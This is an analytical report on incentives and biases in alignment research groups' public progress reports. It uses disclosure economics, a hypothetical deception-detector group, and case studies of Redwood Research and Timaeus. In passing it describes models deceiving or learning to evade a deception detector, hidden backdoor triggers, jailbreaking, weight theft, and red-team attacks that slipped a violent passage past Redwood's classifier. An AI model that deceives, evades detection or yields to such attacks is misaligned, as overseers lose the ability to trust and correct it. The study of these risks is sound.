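# Incentives and biases in alignment research groups' public reports on their own progress

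## What does an alignment group's public self-report say, and who relies on it?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in the field, says the problem is hard because trained systems can act as if they had goals, and people struggle to understand or control those goals. Large AI companies and some universities and governments employ alignment teams. Several dozen small independent organisations also work on alignment, and many of them depend on grants.

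A self-report is any public statement in which a research group describes or judges its own progress, whether in an annual update, a funding appeal or a job advertisement. These small organisations publish many such statements. Donors, recruits and other researchers rely on them because they have little else to judge a group by.

### The groups and their funders

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, including university groups and company teams. The field covers alignment and related subjects such as AI security. The organisations have 645 full-time staff in total, but a few large ones account for much of that number, and more than half have five people or fewer. ARC has four, and Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, has eight. The headcounts are one person's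 estimates, and commenters objected that many people do safety research without working at an organisation labelled as AI safety.

Budgets vary even more. The team that became Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,200 from donors on one website. FAR.AI, which the same list puts at about fifteen people, announced over $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The extreme case is Resolution, which researchers from Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) founded in 2026. Its announcement, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Most groups still have about five people and a modest grant, but the best-funded ones are now much larger.

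Philanthropists pay for much of this work, and four funders have backed many of the small groups. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of the four and mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

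The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz. Part-time recommenders evaluate its applicants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), they recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63.13 million across 115 grants in the main round of 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 each on average. EA Funds closed the fund in August 2026 and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will typically stay below $150,000. Manifund is a website where anyone can post a funding proposal, and where proposals and the donations they receive are public. Some of the money comes from "regrantors", who know the field and spend a budget from Manifund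 as they see fit. About 167 projects received $7.05 million through the site in the first ten months of 2026.

Governments have also begun to fund alignment research. UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that includes money from companies and philanthropists and received more than 800 applications in its first round.

### Six kinds of report and their readers

Two terms recur in these documents. A research agenda is a group's linked set of hypotheses and projects meant to lead to a stated goal. Runway is the time a group can keep operating on the money it has.

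| Kind of self-report | What the group puts in it | Main readers | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual or other periodic update | Papers, findings, events, plans | Current donors, collaborators | Whether to renew support or build on the work |
| Fundraising post | Past results, proposed projects, budget, runway | Prospective donors | Whether to give, and how much |
| Agenda overview | Hypotheses, open problems, the route to the goal | Researchers, expert advisers to funders | Whether the direction deserves effort |
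| Hiring post | Mission, team, plans, pay | Job candidates | Whether to leave a job or a degree |
| Retrospective | What worked, what failed, what the group would change | Other groups, funders | What to copy and what to avoid |
| Close-out report | What a grant paid for and what came of it | The grant's donors, later donors checking the record | Whether to trust the team with more |

Posts seldom fit in one row. The first progress update from Timaeus (2024) moves from findings to a request for senior researchers, computing power and money. Resolution's launch post is mostly an agenda overview and ends as a job advertisement. The same sentence about results therefore has to serve several readers with different needs. A researcher thinking of using the method wants to know where it failed. A candidate with another offer cares more about whether the group will still exist in two years, and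 a donor wants to know what another $100,000 would buy.

Close-out reports are more useful than other self-reports in one respect, because the proposal has already set out what the grantee has to account for. On its form, Manifund asks grantees for the results of each subproject, any major changes from the proposal, and a breakdown of spending. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) covers all four projects in the original request, including one that the group never did. Grantees can still give little detail, however. When Farnik, an alignment researcher, closed a grant of her own, she referred to an earlier update for the results and said in one line that all the money had gone on her salary.

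Readers rely more on these documents when they can find out less elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants themselves and find most of them through their own research, so a public post is only part of what they see. Someone browsing Manifund with $500 to give may have only the proposal and the comments under it.

Even a funder's own reviewer can be in much the same position. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) reviewed Manifund's first grant to the Timaeus team and admitted to being badly placed to judge the agenda's chances independently. Richardson relied instead on endorsements from respected researchers, the papers that had appeared since the grant, and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and concluded from these that the agenda had proved worth pursuing. Richardson describes the review as low-confidence opinions, and it is only one person's account.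 Still, the talks and several of the papers also appear in Timaeus's own update, so a funder's assessment can draw on much the same material as the group's assessment of itself.

### Outputs, hypotheses and alignment

Self-reports often run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

- The output claim: "we produced outputs", such as papers, software, courses or talks.
- The hypothesis claim: "our hypothesis was supported", meaning that experiments or proofs came out the way the agenda predicted.
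- The alignment claim: "alignment is closer to being solved", so that people are better able to make powerful AI systems do what they intend.

A hypothetical group, Larch, illustrates how much these can differ. It has four researchers, a $600,000 grant and an agenda built on the idea that a recognisable pattern appears in a language model's internal activity when the model is about to deceive someone, and that a simple detector can learn to spot it. After a year, Larch has published two papers, released a software library and given nine talks. Anyone can confirm the output claim with an online search.

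The hypothesis claim has weaker support. Larch tried its detector on six small models, and it worked on two. Even on those two, it caught only lies that the researchers had instructed the model to tell. The four failures may be a negative result, meaning evidence that the hypothesis fails where Larch expected it to hold. Or Larch may have trained the detector badly, in which case the failures are an uninformative null and don't show whether the hypothesis is wrong.

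Even if the detector had worked on all six, the alignment claim would also require it to work on models thousands of times larger and on lies nobody had asked for. It would have to keep working after developers started training models against it, which might teach a model to deceive in ways the detector misses. Some developer would also have to use it. Larch's year of work doesn't address any of this, but a reader who sees two papers and nine talks under the heading "Progress on detecting deceptive AI" could easily think it does.

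Conversely, a group that refutes its own hypothesis and publishes little may still have helped the field by ruling out an approach that doesn't work. Resolution's founders allow for this when they write that they'll use their grant either to speed up progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

### Why outsiders struggle to check the alignment claim

There is no agreed measure of progress on alignment. Researchers test how present-day models behave, always in situations they control, but the alignment claim is about what more capable systems will do in situations nobody controls. Resolution's agenda centres on this gap. Its founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to large, long-running tasks in the world. They argue that the AI companies' mostly empirical methods don't provide such reasons, and they don't claim to have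 them yet either.

Readers therefore rely on stand-ins such as papers, endorsements and funding, and they prefer work with high legibility, meaning work whose value an outsider can easily judge. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), itself a fundraising post, treats the 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus as if it were an investment, and calculates from later funding that it would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million. The later funding shows that other funders came to value the team, but it is weak evidence about alignment, partly because early money helps attract more. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus told Richardson that publicity from the first grant had probably played a significant part in winning the next ones.

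Long timelines make progress reports even harder to check. Some agendas depend on a theory of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that doesn't exist yet. Resolution's founders call the understanding of deep learning an unfinished scientific project. They note that mathematicians have proved convergence guarantees for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that no existing theory nonprofit has yet affected how companies build their largest models. Such an agenda may take many years to succeed, if it ever does. Until then, a sound agenda and a hopeless one can look much the same from outside, since both produce papers and neither has changed how anyone trains a frontier model.

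EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to produce little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. That's a reasonable way to fund speculative research, but it means that a year without results, or even three, needn't count against a group.

A group can set itself a milestone that outsiders can check. ARC is trying to predict properties of a neural network's outputs by reasoning about its internal structure. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of that agenda, gives the current goal as predictions certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling, which means running the network many times and observing its outputs. A competent outsider could test whether the method meets that goal. How much success would matter is still an open question. In that summary, the step from the milestone to aligned systems begins with "if successful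 for safety-relevant properties", and only a few specialists are equipped to judge how likely that condition is to be met.

### Four ways a report can go wrong

Dishonesty is only one reason a self-report might leave readers with too rosy a picture. Larch could mislead its readers in four ways, and fixing one may not fix another.

A group lies when it states something it knows to be false. Larch would be lying if it wrote that the detector had worked on five models. The remedy is for someone to obtain the code and data, rerun the test, and publish the discrepancy.

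Selective disclosure means reporting some of the evidence one holds and withholding the rest, without stating anything false. Larch describes the two models on which the detector worked and does not mention the other four. Rerunning the published tests would only confirm the reported results. Readers need the attempt count, which is the number of projects or experiments the group tried, including those that led to no publication. Preregistration also helps. The group publicly records its hypotheses, methods and success criteria before anyone has the results, so readers can see when an experiment is missing.

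Suppose instead that Larch publishes all six results, but puts them in an appendix and opens with the two successes and a sentence about "a new era of honest machines". This is favourable framing, which means describing a disclosed result in a tone or context that makes it look stronger than it is. A summary by someone with no stake in the group might help, as might a rule that the opening paragraph must give the number of models and the kind of lie. More disclosure won't help, since Larch has already disclosed everything.

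Finally, Larch's researchers may report every result soberly but believe, on too little evidence, that the four failures are engineering problems that another year will fix. Sunk-cost reasoning, which means continuing a project because of what one has spent on it rather than what one expects it to yield, can contribute to this sincere overconfidence. Penalties for dishonesty don't prevent it, because nobody has been dishonest. Guarding against it requires critics who don't share the group's hopes, dated predictions that can turn out wrong, and a stopping rule, which is a condition stated in advance under which the group will abandon the line of work.

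When a statement such as "We have validated our approach" is false, a reader often can't tell from the text alone whether it is a lie, a careless phrase or an honest mistake, because that depends on what the writer knew and believed. Lies are easiest to expose when they concern facts that are easy to check, such as the number of papers or the accuracy of a detector. There is almost no way to check a statement that alignment is now closer, and the writer can be wrong for years in good faith.

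## How can a report mislead when every statement in it is true?

Larch, the imaginary group with the lie detector, could give readers too high an opinion of its agenda just by leaving out the projects that failed. How much this misleads them depends mostly on how many projects Larch tried.

### Two successes out of how many?

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Larch's agenda is sound, meaning that its central hypothesis is right. If it is sound, each project has a 60% chance of success, since some will fail through bad luck or poor execution. If it is unsound, each project still has a 20% chance of success. Larch's annual update describes two successful projects, and every sentence about them is true.

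Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agenda is sound once the reader has seen this evidence:

P(sound | evidence) = P(sound) × P(evidence | sound) ÷ [P(sound) × P(evidence | sound) + P(unsound) × P(evidence | unsound)]

One reader assumes that Larch tried two projects and that both worked:

- If the agenda is sound, two successes in two attempts have probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Multiplied by the prior of 0.2, that makes 0.072.
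- If it is unsound, they have probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Multiplied by 0.8, that makes 0.032.
- The chance that the agenda is sound is 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.032), or 69%.

Another reader knows that Larch tried five projects and that the other three failed. Two successes and three failures can come in ten different orders, so the sums become:

- If the agenda is sound, 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.2304. Multiplied by 0.2, that makes 0.0461.
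- If it is unsound, 10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.2048. Multiplied by 0.8, that makes 0.1638.
- The chance that the agenda is sound is 0.0461 ÷ (0.0461 + 0.1638), or 22%.

The second reader has learned almost nothing from a year of Larch's work, because two successes out of five is a rate of 40%, halfway between the 60% expected of a sound agenda and the 20% expected of an unsound one.

Working with odds gives the same numbers more quickly. The odds that the agenda is sound start at 1 to 4. Each success is three times as likely under a sound agenda as under an unsound one, so the two reported successes raise the odds to 9 to 4. Each failure is half as likely (0.4 against 0.8), so every failure that Larch left out should halve the odds.

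| Projects tried | Successes | Failures | Chance that the agenda is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 53% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 12% |

All five versions of Larch could publish the same update, so the attempt count matters a great deal. A careful reader who doesn't know it can only average over the possibilities. If two attempts and five attempts seem equally likely beforehand, and Larch reports every success, that average is 38%. This is too low for a Larch that succeeded in both of its two attempts and too high for one that failed three times.

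In practice, counting attempts requires deciding which ones Larch would have reported if they had worked. An abandoned project counts, but fifty crashed runs on the way to one experiment do not. The calculation is also less accurate when projects are not independent. If all three failures came from the same faulty dataset, they should count as closer to one failure, and two successes that share a dataset should count for less than two.

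The first reader ends up at 69% whatever Larch's reason for leaving out the failures, whether it hid them to win a grant or nobody had time to write them up.

### Why silence might give a group away

A shrewd reader would wonder what Larch left out. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this suspicion is enough to lead to full disclosure.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So the seller can do no better than state the true number.

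Suppose a research group's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and every group can prove its quality. If they all stay silent, readers assume each is average, at 0.5. Every group above 0.5 then gains by disclosing. The groups still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. At each step, the best of the silent groups are above the silent average, so they have a reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until readers assume that any silent group is the worst possible.

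Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that bears on their decision. When a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman in Milgrom's model reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer allows for that.

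Many updates have room for only a few highlights, so this second version may be more realistic. If Larch has space for two of its five projects, it would have left out a third success too, and a reader can conclude only that at least two of the five worked. The probability of that is 0.91 if the agenda is sound and 0.26 if it is unsound, so the chance that it is sound becomes 46%. Knowing the number of attempts helps readers, but they also need to know how the other three projects turned out.

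Milgrom acknowledges that his main result requires, in effect, that the buyer be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that in a more realistic model the number of pieces of data would be random and impossible to verify, and he leaves that model for others to develop. For a research group, the corresponding number is how many attempts it made.

### When readers can't tell whether there is anything to hide

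Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why company managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the firm's future earnings. His answer, in its simplest form, is that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any information. A manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news, because managers with no news can't prove that they have none.

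How much can groups hide in this way? Let q be the chance that a group holds evidence of its quality, which again is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Groups that hold evidence disclose it if their quality is above some threshold T and stay silent if it is below. Readers who see no evidence could be looking at either of these:

- A group that has none. These make up a share 1 − q of all groups, and their average quality is 0.5.
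- A group that is hiding a poor result. These make up a share qT, and their average quality is T/2.

The best estimate of a silent group's quality is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT]

A group exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, or it would switch. If it discloses, readers rate it T. Setting the estimate for silent groups equal to T and multiplying out gives:

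qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

With q = 0.5, this becomes T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With q = 0.9, it becomes 9T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is (√10 − 1)/9, or about 0.24. So when readers think there is a 50% chance that a group holds evidence, every group below 0.41 that has evidence withholds it. The threshold falls to 0.24 at 90% and is still about 0.09 at 99%.

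Readers in this model are right on average but misjudge particular groups. At q = 0.5, groups that are hiding results have an average quality of about 0.21, but readers rate them 0.41. Groups that have no results yet average 0.5 and get the same 0.41 rating. At q = 0.9, more than two-thirds of the groups that report nothing are hiding results, so readers lower their rating of a group with no results yet to 0.24.

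Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford University, suggests that Dye's approach suits research and development such as clinical trials, where results are verifiable but arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. He thinks it suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm almost always has some information about its own earnings. An alignment group's experiments look more like clinical trials. Donors know that Larch's four researchers worked all year, but not whether they tested the detector on a seventh model in March.

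q moves closer to 1 when readers know which evidence ought to exist. They can learn this from a funding request that names specific projects or, for a single experiment, from its preregistration.

A group may also stay silent because disclosing takes effort, even when everyone knows that the evidence exists. Smith's notes cover this case too. If the effort is as bad for a group as losing c from its quality rating, the group at the threshold T is indifferent when T − c equals the silent average, T/2, so T = 2c. Suppose that writing up a failed project takes a month, and that Larch would give up 0.1 of its rating to have the month back. It will then leave out anything below 0.2. Readers can't tell this silence from concealment, and in this model it reduces what they know by the same amount.

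### Are readers sceptical enough?

All of these results depend on readers being exactly as suspicious of silence as they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about withheld information.

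Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The problem seems to be what they believed silence meant, because they acted in line with their stated beliefs.

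Even a minority of trusting readers can stop the unravelling. Return to the case where every group holds evidence, and suppose that a quarter of readers take a silent group to be average, at 0.5, while the rest correctly take it to be T/2. If a group cares about its average rating, the threshold satisfies T = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × T/2, so T = 0.2. A fifth of all groups now stay silent, although everybody knows that they have something to report. If half the readers are trusting, a third of groups stay silent. (These figures only illustrate the mechanism and aren't results from the experiment.)

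The participants weren't grant-makers, and a professional who reads fifty proposals a year may be harder to fool. But readers of alignment reports tend to lack feedback. A receiver in a laboratory can learn within minutes what a sender was hiding, while someone who gives $500 to Larch may never find out about the three failed projects. If Larch's agenda is hopeless, that may not become clear for ten years.

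### Statements that nobody can check

The models so far assume that every disclosure is true. That is reasonable for a claim about the number of apples for sale, because a buyer can count them. Grossman's example of a claim his argument doesn't cover is a doctor's announcement, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." The patient can't verify this, partly because "best" is too vague. Explaining the doctor's real contribution to the study of ulcers might require giving the patient four years of medical training.

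*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two approaches. In one, people can withhold information but can't lie. The other studies what economists call cheap talk, statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. Its founding paper, Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), shows that a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the reader's will, in effect, report only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.

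A small example shows how the ranges arise. Larch knows its own quality and would like readers to rate it 0.1 higher than it deserves. It doesn't want a higher rating than that, which would bring commitments it couldn't meet. It can call its year "disappointing" or "promising". Suppose it says "disappointing" whenever its quality is below a. Readers who understand this will estimate its quality as a/2 when they see "disappointing" and (1 + a)/2 when they see "promising". When its quality is exactly a, Larch must be indifferent between the two words, so the rating it wants, a + 0.1, has to lie midway between those estimates. Solving this gives a = 0.3.

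"Promising" therefore covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and a reader who understands how groups talk should take it to mean about 0.65. If Larch wanted an extra 0.02 instead of 0.1, readers could distinguish up to five grades in its reports. If it wanted an extra 0.25 or more, readers would learn nothing from its wording. They would also learn nothing from a group that wants the highest possible rating whatever its quality, since it would call every year promising.

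A progress report mixes checkable evidence with cheap talk, sometimes within a sentence. An update from Larch might contain all of these:

| Statement | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| "We published two papers." | Yes, with a search. |
| "The detector caught 80% of the lies in our test." | Yes, if Larch releases its code and data. |
| "We tried five projects." | In part. Records can prove that there were five, but not that there was no sixth. |
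| "The three failures were engineering problems." | Hardly ever. Someone would have to redo the work. |
| "By the end of 2027 the detector will catch 80% of lies in a model ten times larger." | Not yet, but anyone with access to the results can check it in 2028. |
| "This is one of the most promising routes to alignment." | No. |

In general, readers can check output claims, and they can check hypothesis claims as far as the group has released its materials. They can check almost no alignment claims, so a group risks little by making them even if they are false. The attempt count is easier to check than alignment claims but harder to check than output claims.

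Grossman offers a partial solution. When a buyer can't verify quality directly, a seller can guarantee something that depends on quality and is easy to observe. A car manufacturer, for example, can guarantee against breakdowns, which are obvious even to buyers who can't judge how well the car was built. The prediction about 2027 would work in a similar way if Larch stood to lose something by missing it, because without a penalty Larch loses nothing by being optimistic.

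### Do the models describe alignment groups?

The unravelling argument mostly holds even though an alignment group, unlike the sender in most of these models, usually doesn't know whether its agenda is sound. Milgrom's salesman needs only to hold data that bear on quality, and Larch certainly knows its own test results. The argument is weaker when a group misreads its data. If Larch sincerely believes that its three failures were bugs, it may leave them out as irrelevant, without thinking that it is withholding bad news. Asking Larch how many projects it started might reveal the omission, but asking whether it has hidden anything won't, since it would honestly answer no.

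The simplest versions also involve a single sale. Grossman assumes that buyer and seller will never deal with each other again, because that gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. Larch, however, will ask the same few funders for more money next year. Smith points out that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and that one reason may be to build a reputation for openness. Repeated reporting can also encourage delay. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) object that the earlier models deal with a single piece of information, whereas real firms receive several over time and must consider what they might learn next. A group with a poor result in March could reasonably wait to see whether June brings a better one to publish beside it.

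Not everyone who holds evidence hopes that readers will think well of its subject. In a model by Gao and Lu (2024), an investor bets on a firm's shares and then decides which findings about the firm to publish. The investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether it exists, probably because an investor can profit from bad news as well as good. Alignment groups are nearly always betting that their own agendas will succeed, so they more closely resemble Dye's managers. An outside critic with no agenda to protect has less reason to withhold a failed replication.

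The most serious objection is that writers and readers in this field often want the same thing. Many alignment researchers would rather a rival solved the problem than nobody did, and donors want it solved too. In Crawford and Sobel's model, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. This similarity is a good reason to take a group's informal judgements more seriously than a salesman's.

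Even if Larch's researchers and the donor share a goal, they can disagree about who should get the next $600,000. The researchers chose their agenda because they think it's better than the alternatives. If they are sincere, they expect the money to do more good with them than elsewhere, so they want the donor to rate Larch more highly than the donor would after seeing everything. This difference of opinion can make their reports less informative in much the same way as self-interest would. The effect may even be harder to notice, because leaving out three confusing failures can seem to them like helping the donor reach the right decision.

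## How well have past self-reports matched what came later?

Readers who can't check a progress report today may be able to check it in two years, if the group returns to the subject. Redwood Research, Timaeus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) each published a hopeful account of a line of work and later a less hopeful one. The useful questions in each case are what the group claimed or promised, what it said afterwards, who made the correction, and what outsiders still don't know.

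### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment group, spent several months on a toy problem in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and adds a fourth, in which nobody may get hurt. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a much more powerful system might cause. The team originally wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed. They thought it would have been the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, and that building it would have required inventing methods useful for aligning more advanced AI.

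Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, describe what the team built. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that a proposed sentence contains an injury, and the system discards every sentence that scores above a threshold. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story snippets. They then put it through adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and adding them to its training data. There were three rounds:

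1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but still got a low score.
2. GPT-3, an older language model, paraphrased the passages that had fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

To measure robustness, the team timed how long contractors took to find new failures. With the rewriting tool, they averaged 13 minutes for the original classifier and 26 for the final one, compared with 20 and 44 minutes without it. To measure reliability on ordinary stories, the team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of those.

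Adversarial training doubled the effort needed for an attack but made no visible difference to ordinary failures. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the low failure rate came mainly from a strict threshold. The system discarded any snippet with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters hardly noticed a loss of quality. Two misses are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since the same classifier could easily miss none or four in another test of this size.

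The 2022 blog post that introduced the results gave the unflattering numbers along with the flattering ones, but it framed the results favourably. For instance, Redwood told readers that its tool made failures about 1,000 times cheaper to find. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8, whereas labelling random examples until one turned up would cost about $10,000. But nobody would label random examples if they could ask a person to write a difficult one. A reader objected to the comparison, and Redwood agreed. It said that in follow-up experiments, contractors with the tool had been twice as fast as those without it. That figure is also slightly generous, because the averages in the paper work out at 1.5 times as fast against the original classifier and 1.7 times against the final one.

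Ziegler and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that adversarial training doubled the attack time "without affecting in-distribution performance", meaning performance on ordinary stories. This sounds like good news, since robustness seems to have improved without making performance worse. In September 2022, the team described the same fact as a shortcoming, because adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate.

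In that September correction, the team wrote that they had fallen well short of their target, that the tone of the first post had been "too positive", and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They also added a notice to the original post for later readers.

After publishing the paper, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through. This was a much worse failure than one would expect from the published averages, because most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, such as an indirect hint that someone had been killed the day before. Another follow-up test showed that the classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of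 50%, it classed as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set, although most of them contained an injury. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier picking up telltale signs of those particular attacks.

Redwood made the correction itself, about four months after the paper, and other researchers welcomed it. An outsider had already made part of the argument in a comment on the first post, saying they had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude but the effort needed to find a failure had only doubled. Anyone could have worked out the doubling from the published figures. Finding the exploding-eyes failure required attacking the classifier, which an outsider could also have tried because Redwood had put its tools online.

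It is still unclear whether the method was at fault. The team denied having shown even a clear negative result, because their own choices might explain the failure:

- The model was small, and a few thousand adversarial examples didn't teach it much.
- The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline injuries over blatant ones.
- The team updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tricks.

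Redwood's adversarial training project produced an uninformative null result. Fixing the project's problems would have meant starting almost from scratch, and Redwood moved to simpler tasks where it could learn faster. The team continued to call adversarial training one of the most promising approaches to high-stakes alignment. The project didn't refute that view, but it gave outsiders little reason to share it.

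Success might not have shown much progress on alignment either. When the classifier missed an injury, it was often because it hadn't understood the scene, and a larger model would have understood more scenes. Redwood, however, worries about catastrophes caused by systems that understand very well what they are doing. The team acknowledged this in the correction, saying that many ways of improving its metrics would have taught it little about alignment.

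### What Timaeus promised for 2025

Timaeus's reports are easier to check because several of its plans came with dates. In *Timaeus in 2024*, a review from early 2025, Timaeus expected to finish two projects with UK AISI by April:

- **Singular psychometrics.** When two models get the same score on a test, can singular learning theory help to distinguish one that has memorised the answers from one that has learned the skill?
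- **Weight exfiltration.** How far can anyone compress a model, and what does that imply for theft? A thief has to copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and a smaller file is easier to steal.

The group also aimed to show concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and to apply its techniques to models with tens, possibly hundreds, of billions of parameters during 2025.

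Around the same time, Jesse Hoogland told donors on Manifund that singular psychometrics was "on track" to finish by the end of March 2025 and that he looked forward to sharing a final update in April. The final update came in August 2026, sixteen months late, with an apology. Timaeus reported that it had never published singular psychometrics. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas, which made the project less valuable.

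That close-out follows up on Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a 2024 request for $670,000 to be spent over eight months. The proposal gave a submission date for each project, so the two documents can be compared.

| Project | Planned submission | Outcome, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking: how a model's way of computing changes over a very long prompt | January or February 2025 | Not done. Timaeus studied related questions in a different project. |
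| Simplicity biases: why safety training can hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it | May 2025 | The conceptual part became a position paper. The applied part led to a paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. |
| Backdoor detection: spotting a hidden trigger in a model | May 2025 | No detector. Someone else completed a similar project with a related method. |
| Understanding-based evaluation: testing how a model reaches its answers | September 2025 | Became singular psychometrics, which went unpublished. Some of the remaining ideas went into a paper on compression. |

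None of the four projects ended quite as the proposal described, but two contributed to published papers. The timetable also included a fifth project, on how easily further training can reverse a model's safety training. Timaeus had already started it with the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, and part of the requested money was for finishing partly funded projects. The close-out does not mention this fifth project. Timaeus may have finished it, dropped it, or reported on it elsewhere, but a donor who reads only the close-out won't be reminded of it.

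### Does the missing money explain the missing results?

Timaeus says it did not attempt all four projects because it received only $80,680 and because its priorities changed during the research. Donors gave 12% of what the group had asked for, and that shortfall is a sufficient reason for dropping the work on many-shot jailbreaking and never building a backdoor detector.

The funding gap between $80,680 and $670,000 is a much weaker explanation for the delay to singular psychometrics. Timaeus decided to go straight to this project because the proposal was only partly funded and other projects had opened up new possibilities. When it set the April 2025 deadline, it had around $2.5 million for the year and knew how little had come through Manifund. It also had UK AISI as a partner.

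Changed priorities are harder to assess from outside. A good team drops a project when it finds a better one, but a team whose project failed can give the same explanation. The team's later work provides some evidence, and Timaeus's record here is fairly good because it moved on to work that it published. The explanation that others got there first is also believable, since several groups often have the same idea at about the same time. But it explains only why publishing became less worthwhile, not what the project found. Timaeus might have had a working method that was no longer new, a method that couldn't distinguish memorisation from skill, or half an experiment. If the method failed, other researchers would want to know, even if someone else had had the same idea.

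The weight exfiltration project seems to have gone better. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, take up its technical question, six months after the April deadline. (The match is an inference from the subject; the close-out connects the paper with singular psychometrics instead.) They start from the observation that some networks can tolerate much coarser rounding of their parameters than others, because large changes to those parameters make little difference to what the network does. To a first approximation, the number of bits needed to specify a model within an error tolerance ε is

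λ × log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity at the centre of Timaeus's research. With a tolerance of 1/256, log₂(1/ε) is 8. A model with λ = 1 then needs about 8 bits, and a model with the same number of parameters but λ = 1/4 needs only about 2.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many checkpoints during training, they found the coarsest rounding that kept the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from rising by more than a set amount, and compared it with their estimate of λ. Over much of training the two rose together in nearly a straight line, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fitted lines leave out some checkpoints, and the team claims a linear relationship only in some cases.

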